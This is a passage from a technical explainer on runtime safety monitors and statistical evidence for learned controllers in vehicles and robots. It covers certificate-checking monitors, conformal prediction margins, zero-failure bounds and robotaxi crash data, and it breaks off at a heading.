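It is unknown which runs in these experiments should have triggered an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues slowed the systems' motion by a factor of 20 and weakened some of the controllers to obtain longer runs, and nobody has verified the certificates for the altered systems. An alarm in a run without an injected fault could therefore be correct. If a run with an injected fault produced no alarm, the monitor might have missed a violation, or the system might never have entered a state where the condition fails.

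When the monitor tested only whether the certificate's expected value was not rising, it raised an alarm in 43.1% of faulty runs if it gave nearby states more weight, and in about 11% with either of the other weightings. When the test required the certificate to fall by a small amount per step, the rates on the same runs rose to between 72% and 81%. This stricter condition is easier to violate, so the higher alarm rates do not mean that the monitor detects faults better.

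Stronger faults were not always easier to catch. For one controller with a faulty sensor, the monitor that favours nearby states had a median detection delay of 12,080 readings at an offset of 0.30, but it caught the fault in fewer than half the runs at 0.35 and 0.40. This is probably because a run ends when the system reaches its target, becomes unsafe or leaves the permitted region, so a strong fault can end the run before the monitor has enough readings to detect it.

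### Broken certificates and unsafe runs

Cao and colleagues also tested two systems whose certificates they had proved invalid. In one, they took the oscillator with a valid certificate and added a random push from step 100 on. In the other, they trained both the controller and the certificate as neural networks, and the certificate was invalid from the start. At one state of the second system, B was at most 0.127, but its expected next value was at least 0.133.

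Their main measure is the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs raised an alarm. At the default threshold, this share was 79.9% for the pushed oscillator and 78.4% for the neural system. A starting state counts fully even if only 6% of its runs raise an alarm, so these figures are not detection rates. The share of all runs that raised an alarm was lower, at 47.3% and 46.7%. Some of the remaining runs may never have visited a state where the condition fails.

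Stopping a run at an alarm improved safety in only one of the two systems. The pushed oscillator never became unsafe in a million runs, so although its alarms were correct about the certificate, stopping at them would have prevented no accidents. In the neural system, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. The evidence in this system typically took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level, so the monitor raised no alarms in runs of 100 steps.

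Detection also depended on the monitor's fixed maximum stake, which has no effect on the false-alarm guarantee. Cao and colleagues set this maximum at 100, in addition to the cap of 1/B(x). For the pushed oscillator, no starting state had an alarm rate above 5% unless the maximum was at least 100. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the maximum by testing a range of values, but a designer can test only with faults that someone has thought of.

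### A robot arm with injected faults

In their most realistic test, Cao and colleagues simulated a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped boundary around its workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier function on 20 fault-free runs but did not verify it.

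They injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Each fault was tested in 30 runs of up to 15 seconds, with 20 readings per second. An alarm cut the motion command to zero and locked the brakes. Because a missed exit would be serious, the researchers used a threshold that favours early alarms, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%.

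With the protective stop, 19 of the 180 faulty runs (10.56%) left the box, compared with 83 (46.11%) without it. The number fell from 20 to 7 for the 25-newton push and from 12 to 0 for the rotation with the unresponsive motor. In the runs where an alarm came before the arm would have left the box, the median warning time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

Many of the remaining failures happened too fast for the monitor to gather enough evidence. In some runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds. A higher threshold made this worse. With a constant threshold, 22.22% of the faulty runs were unsafe despite the stop, compared with 36.11% with a threshold that demands stronger evidence early in the run.

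The stop reduced the number of completed runs only from 12 (6.67%) to 10 (5.56%), because the faults alone had ruined nearly every task. All 12 runs completed without the stop were under the 10-newton push, which never drove the arm out of the box, so for that fault the stop led to two fewer completed tasks without preventing any exits from the box. Across all six faults, the monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed inside the box without the stop.

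The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, and the arm completed 26 tasks with or without the stop. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise no alarms in 30 such runs about a fifth of the time.

The speed of a failure matters as much for an aircraft or car as it does for the arm. If the taxiing aircraft from the earlier example stopped correcting its course while pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, it would reach the runway's edge in about 12 seconds. A monitor taking ten readings per second would get 115 readings in that time, but the shortest median delay in the control table is 732 readings. The monitor could raise an alarm in time only if the failure violated the certificate much more severely than the faults in that table did. A total loss of steering might do so, but a slight bias in the camera's position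 estimate might not.

### Retraining on the flagged runs

Monitors can also collect training data. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. They monitored 1,000 runs, added the states that triggered an alarm to the training data, and retrained both the controller and its barrier function.

Retraining on alarms from a monitor that flags only unsafe states raised the share of time that the drone stayed out of those states from 93.99% to 96.61%. Retraining instead on alarms from CertPM, which also checks the certificate, raised it to 99.13%, even though CertPM contributed fewer examples (548 against 878). The kind of example therefore seems to have mattered more than the number, perhaps because certificate violations can show where trouble starts.

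The certificate improved too. B was at least zero 100% of the time, up from 87.03%, and the rate condition held 90.66% of the time, up from 45.38%. PredPM, the monitor that estimates the time left before a violation, gave similar results, and its best figure for the rate condition was 91.67%. These certificates still don't prove safety, because the rate condition would have to hold all the time.

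The safety rate is the share of time spent in safe states, not the share of safe runs. In a two-minute run, 99.13% corresponds to about one second in unsafe states, down from seven. Yu and colleagues averaged these results over 50 new runs. They counted the violations each monitor found but not those it missed, so their experiments do not give a detection rate.

In the second test system, a ship among 32 others, the controller was already safe almost all the time, so only the certificate was retrained. Violations became much rarer after a first round with 15,000 monitored runs and a second with 20,000. The method does not guarantee that a retrained controller will be better than the old one, although none was worse in the tests. The paper recommends starting with a controller already safe at least 90% of the time.

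Cao and colleagues corrected the robot arm's commands instead of retraining the large model. For each combination of task and fault, they used three extra runs to estimate how the fault changed the arm's movements, then adjusted the commands to compensate. In the 180 runs with faults, completed tasks rose from 12 to 101 and unsafe runs fell from 83 to 1. They tested the correction on the same faults they had used to estimate it, so the results do not show how well the arm would work with a new fault.

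Early alarms made the correction harder because a run that stops early yields less data. When the bowl task had a rotation of 137 or 180 degrees, the early threshold left fewer than 100 readings for each correction, and 1 of 20 corrected runs succeeded. With the constant threshold, the corrections had 141 and 115 readings, and 16 of 20 runs succeeded.

### How close this is to a real aircraft or car

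As of early December 2026, there appear to be no independent replications of the October experiments, and no flight or road tests of a monitor that checks whether a certificate still holds. The simulations also gave the monitors direct access to the true state, which a vehicle would not. In one of the building faults, for example, the controller received a wrong temperature reading but the monitor received the correct one. On a vehicle, the monitor would have to work from sensor estimates, whose errors could hide a violation or look like one. Cao and colleagues list systems with partly observable states as future work.

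*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes an older experiment that is closer to aviation. It used data from the flight simulator X-Plane to test whether a betting-style monitor could detect a degraded sensor or an unfamiliar environment. Over 100 repeats of up to 200 samples each, the monitor detected every such change and raised no false alarms. This shows that such a monitor can react quickly to a large change in its input data. The experiment did not test whether the change had broken a safety certificate, and a controller may cope well with an unfamiliar scene.

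*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of barrier functions on a modified F-16 fighter jet, covering 14 scenarios over five flights. The system used a model of the aircraft to predict whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it within set limits, such as an altitude floor or a geofence. As the aircraft approached the point where the manoeuvre would no longer work, the system blended it with the pilot's commands. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break them.

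These flights show that a barrier function can work in real time on a full-scale jet. But the system relied on its model of the aircraft and did not test statistically whether the model was still correct. A human pilot also supplied the commands in all 14 scenarios, so the flights provide no direct evidence about learned controllers.

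## How can a monitor warn before a violation happens?

The monitors described so far collect evidence about a certificate that is already failing, and a fast failure can be over before they have enough. A monitor can warn earlier by predicting the vehicle's behavior. It can compute everything the vehicle could do in the next few seconds, which requires a model of the vehicle, or it can forecast what the vehicle will probably do and leave a margin for error, which requires many recorded runs from similar conditions.

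### Verifying the certificate a few seconds ahead

A vehicle visits only a tiny part of the states in which its certificate is supposed to hold. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies the certificate only on the states the vehicle could soon reach. At each reading, the monitor computes an enclosure, which is a region containing every state the vehicle could reach within a short time horizon. It then checks the certificate's conditions throughout the enclosure and warns if any of them fail.

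Take the car that is 5 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s, with an acceleration anywhere between −4 and 4 m/s². Half a second later, it will be between 3 and 4 m from the wall, moving at between 1 and 5 m/s. At full acceleration it would be 3 m away at 5 m/s, where the certificate allows only 2 m/s, so the monitor warns. The warning may turn out to be unnecessary, because the real controller might have braked. (Unlike the predictive policy monitor's approximate search, a correct enclosure cannot miss the fastest failure.)

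Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound. If it has not warned by time t, the certificate's conditions hold along the whole trace up to time t + h, where h is the time that a recovery needs. The theorem has three requirements:

- The enclosure really does contain every state the system could reach.
- The verifier gives the right answer for any region, so it has to know the system's dynamics.
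- Each check looks 2ε + h ahead and finishes in less than ε, the time between readings.

Suppose readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and the taxiing aircraft needs 3 seconds to stop. Each check must then cover 3.2 seconds, because the computation can take up to 0.1 seconds, the aircraft relies on the result for another 0.1 seconds until the next one arrives, and 3 verified seconds must still remain for stopping. If a check takes longer than 0.1 seconds, the monitor can run several in parallel, each covering a longer period to make up for the delay.

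The paper uses a grid to compare checking the whole space with checking a single trace. If the certificate and the system change no faster than a known rate, a verifier can check closely spaced points and draw conclusions about the gaps between them. With 100 points per dimension and six dimensions, covering the whole space takes 100⁶, or 10¹², points, while covering one trace takes about 100. The actual reduction is smaller because the trace is not known in advance, so the monitor has to check an enclosure around it. An enclosure that spans a tenth of the range in every dimension would contain about a million points, a millionth of the number needed for the whole space.

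The test case was a simulated satellite with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, that approaches another satellite and must stay within its line of sight. The certificates were neural networks that divide the state space into pieces and are linear on each, so the monitor could check them one piece at a time instead of using a grid. The monitor checked them only when the enclosure contained an unsafe state, because otherwise the satellite was safe for the whole horizon whether or not the certificate held.

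A conventional verifier proved the two smallest certificates valid in 50 and 253 seconds and found the largest invalid in 6 seconds. It gave no answer on the remaining one within two hours. The monitor never warned about the two valid certificates. For the largest one, it warned in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. For the certificate the verifier could not resolve, the numbers were 5 and 164. Longer horizons produce more warnings because the enclosure grows to include more states where the certificate fails. The experiments did not measure how many of the runs with warnings would have ended badly.

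An average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between readings. But the theorem holds only if every check finishes in time, and checks take longest near the edge of the certified region, where the enclosure meets many pieces and a warning matters most. The guarantee also no longer applies if a gust is stronger than the model allows, because the vehicle can then leave the enclosure.

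### Scoring a whole trace

A forecasting monitor evaluates the requirement itself on a predicted trace, so it does not need a certificate. Most of the research uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing quantities that change over time, to express these requirements. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the aircraft is within 10 m of the centreline". STL combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with "always" and "eventually" over a stated period.

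Each requirement also has a robustness score, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The rules are simple:

- For an inequality, the score is the margin by which it holds. At 6 m from the centreline, "within 10 m" scores 4.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

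If the aircraft's distance from the centreline goes from 6 m to 7.5 m and then 8 m, "always within 10 m" scores 2. If it goes from 4 m to 2 m and then 0.7 m, "eventually within 1 m" scores 0.3.

STL can express requirements beyond staying out of a forbidden region. One test in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) required a car that had drifted too far from the middle of its lane to return close to the middle within five seconds and then stay there for another five.

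### Adding a margin to the forecast

A monitor could use a learned forecaster to predict the rest of the trace, then compute the trace's robustness and warn if the score is negative. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, compared several forecasters on simulated taxiing and driving and found that a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network designed to forecast many time steps at once, was best at predicting imminent violations. But a forecast alone gives no limit on how often the predicted robustness will be too high.

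Lindemann and colleagues obtained such a limit with conformal prediction, a method that turns past prediction errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Theirs was the first predictive monitor to have a formal guarantee while using ordinary neural-network forecasters and assuming nothing about the shape of the distribution of traces. It works as follows:

1. Record n calibration traces that played no part in training the forecaster.
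2. For each one, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive result means the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. Here α is the acceptable probability of a larger error.
4. During operation, subtract the margin from the predicted robustness and warn if the result is negative.

With 99 calibration traces and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the new trace comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin. If the margin for the taxiing aircraft is 1.5 m, the monitor warns at a predicted robustness of 1.2 m but not at 2 m.

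In a simulated F-16, Lindemann and colleagues predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They set the margin for prediction error using 5,680 calibration flights and α = 5%. The error was within the margin in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the monitor cleared broke the limit. They also tested two neural-network controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane, with 200 calibration runs each. Across two requirements, the error was within the margin in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, and the monitor wrongly cleared at most two.

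The result of 92 is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new traces. With 200 calibration runs and a 95% target, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

### The price of a small error level

The margin has to be one of the n recorded errors, so its position in the ranking cannot exceed n:

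(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1

If there are fewer traces, the margin is infinite and the monitor always warns. An error level of 5% needs at least 19 calibration traces, and 0.001 needs 999. At exactly 999, the margin is the largest error in the whole set, so a single freak run can make the monitor useless. An error level of one in a billion needs 999,999,999 traces. If each lasts ten seconds, recording them takes about 317 years of operation. (The amount of failure-free driving or flying needed to show that failures are rare runs into a similar problem.)

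Some designs need even more calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues also tried bounding the error in the predicted state at every future step, then taking the worst robustness that those bounds allow. This shows which part of a requirement is in danger, but it divides α among the steps. The F-16 test had 200 steps, so each step had an error level of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. They did not try the method on the car because 200 runs were too few. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for this extra data by giving each trace a single score, its largest scaled error over all steps.

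### An average over traces, not a promise about this one

The conformal guarantee limits the traces that the monitor wrongly clears as a share of all traces, not as a share of dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drives would end in a violation. An error level of 5% allows up to 500 wrong clearances on average, so a monitor could miss all 100 violations and still satisfy the guarantee.

Calibrating a monitor separately on dangerous cases can help it catch more of them. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using models that take a simulated camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and predict whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Uncalibrated, one such model flagged 4.6% of the unsafe frames. With a 90% target and one margin shared by safe and unsafe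 cases, it flagged 70.9%. With separate margins, it flagged 89.6% of the unsafe frames but also 51.8% of the safe ones.

Only one alarm in four was correct, even though about a sixth of the test frames were unsafe. In ordinary traffic, where collisions are far rarer, almost every alarm would be false. With separate calibration, the sample size in the formula is also limited to recorded violations, so an error level of 0.001 requires 999 of them. In practice, these have to come from a simulator.

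A similar problem arises when a vehicle has several options, such as a car at a junction that might be safe if it turns but unsafe if it goes straight on. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) points out that average accuracy can hide poor predictions for rare manoeuvres when predictions for common ones are accurate. Its method generates many possible futures, sorts them by manoeuvre and calibrates each group separately. The guarantee then holds for each manoeuvre, but each needs its own 1/α − 1 traces, including the rare ones.

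Marques and colleagues cite a proof that no method can give a guarantee for every individual input from finite data without further assumptions, so splitting the data more finely does not lead to a guarantee for the present situation. Their monitor gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one, which can make the margin fit better, but the guarantee is still an average over unsafe cases.

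A guarantee can also be an average over time. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) estimated from images how well recent motion had met a requirement, and compared two guarantees at a 90% level. The first holds at a randomly chosen moment, so it allows nearly nine wrong bounds on average in a recording with 88 time steps. The second holds at every moment of a run simultaneously. This matters more for a monitor that runs continuously, because one wrong clearance can be enough to cause an accident.

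Monitors can certify safety less often under the stronger, whole-run guarantee. On real driving data from Waymo, the distance ahead was safe almost all the time. Under the random-moment guarantee, the better of two monitors could certify a safe distance over a window of five readings at 96.9% of time steps. Under the whole-run guarantee, that monitor could do so at 64.1% of time steps and the other at 75.4%. The F-16 and car tests avoided this problem by making one prediction per run, at a time fixed in advance.

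### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the new trace comes from the same source as the calibration traces. A simulator can supply a million traces cheaply, but a real aircraft on a real runway is a different source. Zhao and colleagues allow for a limited difference, measured for example by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If this distance is at most s, the monitor can keep its error level α by calibrating as if the level were α − s. The minimum number of traces becomes

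n ≥ 1/(α − s) − 1

With an error level α of 5% and a gap s of 4% between simulator and reality, the minimum number of runs rises from 19 to 99. Once s reaches α, no amount of data is enough. A monitor with an error level of 0.001 therefore needs a simulator with s below 0.001, and somebody has to justify that figure. In an F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the altitude noise from 3 to 3.5 feet and used s = 0.142. The monitor adjusted for the gap reached its 80% target, while the ordinary one fell short. In a robot-arm test, they estimated s from 800 runs of each kind, which gives an approximation rather than a proven limit.

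There are two other ways to deal with change. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration traces by how much more or less likely each is in deployment, but those weights must also be estimated. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after each error that exceeds it and narrowing it slightly otherwise. At a 5% target, one such error widens the margin as much as 19 successes narrow it. This keeps the long-run share of such errors at 5% even if conditions keep changing, but it doesn't guarantee that rate at any particular moment, and the margin widens only after an error has exceeded it.

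The standard version also reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that widens the margin more after a severe violation. In its experiments, violations were less frequent and less severe than with the standard method. Both versions still limit only long-run averages, so they are better suited to a controller that can recover from small violations than to an aircraft that cannot recover from leaving the runway.

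A conformal monitor can also help in conditions that its guarantee does not cover. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used one to adjust the commands of a learned throttle controller in a simplified F-16 simulation. Under strong disturbances, the aircraft held its target speed in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 without protection and 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move. The gap between 19 and 15 could easily be due to chance. They set the monitor's margin using normal flights, with a 30% error level for each one-step prediction, so the 95% success rate is an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee.

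Local verification depends on assumptions about the world too, but a monitor can sometimes detect when they fail. If the vehicle is outside an enclosure computed a moment earlier, either the model or the sensor is wrong. But a monitor can rarely detect from a single trace that the calibration data no longer apply, because a conformal guarantee allows some large errors even when all its assumptions hold.

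## How much failure-free operation shows that failures are rare?

A monitor that checks for one specific failure, such as leaving the runway, can also count how often that failure occurs. After many runs without one, an engineer can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. As with conformal calibration, halving the bound takes about twice as much data, so demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical amount of operation.

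### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996, and n can also be a number of hours or miles. After 1,000 taxi runs without a failure, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000. Showing that a system meets Denney and Pai's target of one runway departure per million taxi operations would take 3 million runs without a departure.

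95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand.

The limit rises to 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. A vehicle that only just meets its target has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the zero-failure test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle needs a failure rate about 1/28 of the target.

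### One failure per billion hours

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation as the most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that the requirement is met using the zero-failure bound takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft.

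Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies of the system on test, the first failure would take on average 114 years to appear. They then examined several ways to shorten the test.

One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of bug removal. According to a line fitted to this trend, 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the target failure rate. At ten inputs per second, finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

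Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

Testing faster than real time helps only when inputs are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per day would need 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it would still take over a million years.

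Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini found that redundancy with separately written programs helps much less than it would if the programs failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Measuring how often the two actually fail together would require the same impractical amount of testing.

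Littlewood and Strigini's own argument is Bayesian, which means that it starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them with the evidence. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. To claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an assessor must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

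Such a belief needs its own evidence, and a good development process provides less than one might expect. If all ten products built with a method have succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next one will. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing combination of evidence could validate complex software at these levels.

### Miles of driving

Road deaths are an easier target because human drivers set a lower standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 per billion hours at 25 mph. The zero-failure bound then requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night.

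Estimating the rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. If the true rate equaled the human one, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. The same 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale.

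Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange, because 100,000 cars driving one hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that the calculation is for deciding whether to allow mass operation before it begins. Data from 100,000 cars can show whether that decision was right, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

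Some later estimates were also in the billions of miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution (a bell curve), an approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. If there are no crashes, its simplest version gives an error margin of zero, however short the test. The 3/n bound avoids this problem because it uses the exact probability of a test with no crashes.

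### What the robotaxi data show

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers on similar streets. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
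| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The first two differences are far too large to be chance. The third rests on only three crashes, but it is also convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is less than a sixth of 58. The benefit varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

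The comparison with human drivers can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Waymo has to correct the human injury figures for unreported crashes, and it lacks the data to adjust for things like time of day. But a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81% over about 50 million miles. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

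There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Even if nobody had died, the zero-failure limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate is also the wrong comparison for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

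### Adding what engineers already know

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers have evidence about its safety from design reviews, simulations and proofs. Bayesian methods can take this evidence into account, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

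Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real vehicle could go. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits these statements and gives the least favourable conclusion. For n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required level p is at least

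θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only just worse than p, so the two are as hard as possible to distinguish.

In this example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal, ε, is one death per 10 billion miles, about a hundred times better. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. Starting from 50%, it takes 273 million miles, and from 10%, 476 million. The method therefore requires less driving when the prior evidence is stronger.

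After a single death, the 90% assessor needs far more miles, about 1.6 billion if the floor is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, an example that Zhao and colleagues give. The worst case is now that a car meeting the goal would be so safe that a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

The calculation's main weakness is that it depends on the assessor's starting probability. If an assessor starts at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the calculation gives 95% confidence after 69 million miles when it should give 68%. It also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests whose results may be related.

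### Stopping a test early

A sequential test checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The best-known version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible failure rates. Its score is the probability of the results so far under the lower rate, divided by their probability under the higher rate. This score works like the wealth of a betting monitor.

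Suppose a tester wants to decide whether a vehicle fails once in 10,000 runs or once in 1,000, with a 5% risk of either mistake. A sequential test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.0009 after each clean run, and divides it by 10 after each failure. The tester accepts the vehicle when the score reaches 19 and rejects it when the score falls to 1/19. Acceptance takes 3,270 runs with no failures and about 5,830 with one. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs about 6,300 runs, so sequential testing nearly halves the number of runs when there are no failures.

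This saving is useful, but it is too small to make testing against aviation targets practical. Distinguishing a rate of one failure per billion hours from one per 10 billion would still take at least 3.3 billion failure-free hours. The test is also of little use for a vehicle whose true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates, because it could then give either result with substantial probability.

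### Testing in simulation

Statistical model checking applies the same kind of statistics to simulated runs. A program simulates the vehicle repeatedly, checks each trace against a formal requirement, such as an STL formula, and either runs a sequential test or estimates the probability of a violation. A standard formula for the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is

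n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 simulated runs, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 1.84 million. The method treats the neural network as a black box, so it works for networks too large to verify. However, it estimates the failure rate only in simulation, so if the simulator never produces low sun on a wet runway, the estimate leaves out any failures those conditions would cause.

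Ordinary simulation is inefficient for estimating very rare failures because nearly all runs end without one. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then weights each run to correct for the change in its probability. For example, suppose an aircraft leaves the runway only when a gust is more than five standard deviations above average, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 350 million ordinary runs. If the simulator instead draws gusts centred on the five-deviation mark, about half the runs end in failure, and roughly 570 runs are enough for the same precision.

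The accuracy of the result depends on the model of rare gusts. If the real spread of gusts is 10% wider than the model assumes, the true probability is nearly ten times higher than the estimate. Importance sampling can also miss a cause of failure. A simulator set to produce strong gusts from the left will rarely produce failures caused by gusts from the right, so the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

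Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model. They also cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and how to justify a simulator's accuracy.

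### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near misses, such as hard braking or a very small gap to another car, happen much more often than crashes. If past data show how many crashes to expect per thousand near misses, an engineer can estimate a new vehicle's crash rate long before there are enough crashes to estimate it from crashes alone. The estimate is reliable only if the same ratio holds for the new vehicle.

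Waymo's figures show how wrong this kind of assumption can be when injury crashes are used to estimate serious ones. Of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers, 58 (5.7%) would involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate made the cars look more dangerous than they were. A controller that rarely had minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect an obstacle at full speed would look safer than it was.

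Another common substitute is counting disengagements, when a human takes over from the automated system during a test. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements. The number can fall because the car drives better or because test drivers have become more willing to let it continue.

Certificate alarms have the same limitation. Cao and colleagues tested a pushed oscillator that set off many alarms but never became unsafe. Counting those alarms as near misses would have greatly overstated the danger.

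### Software updates

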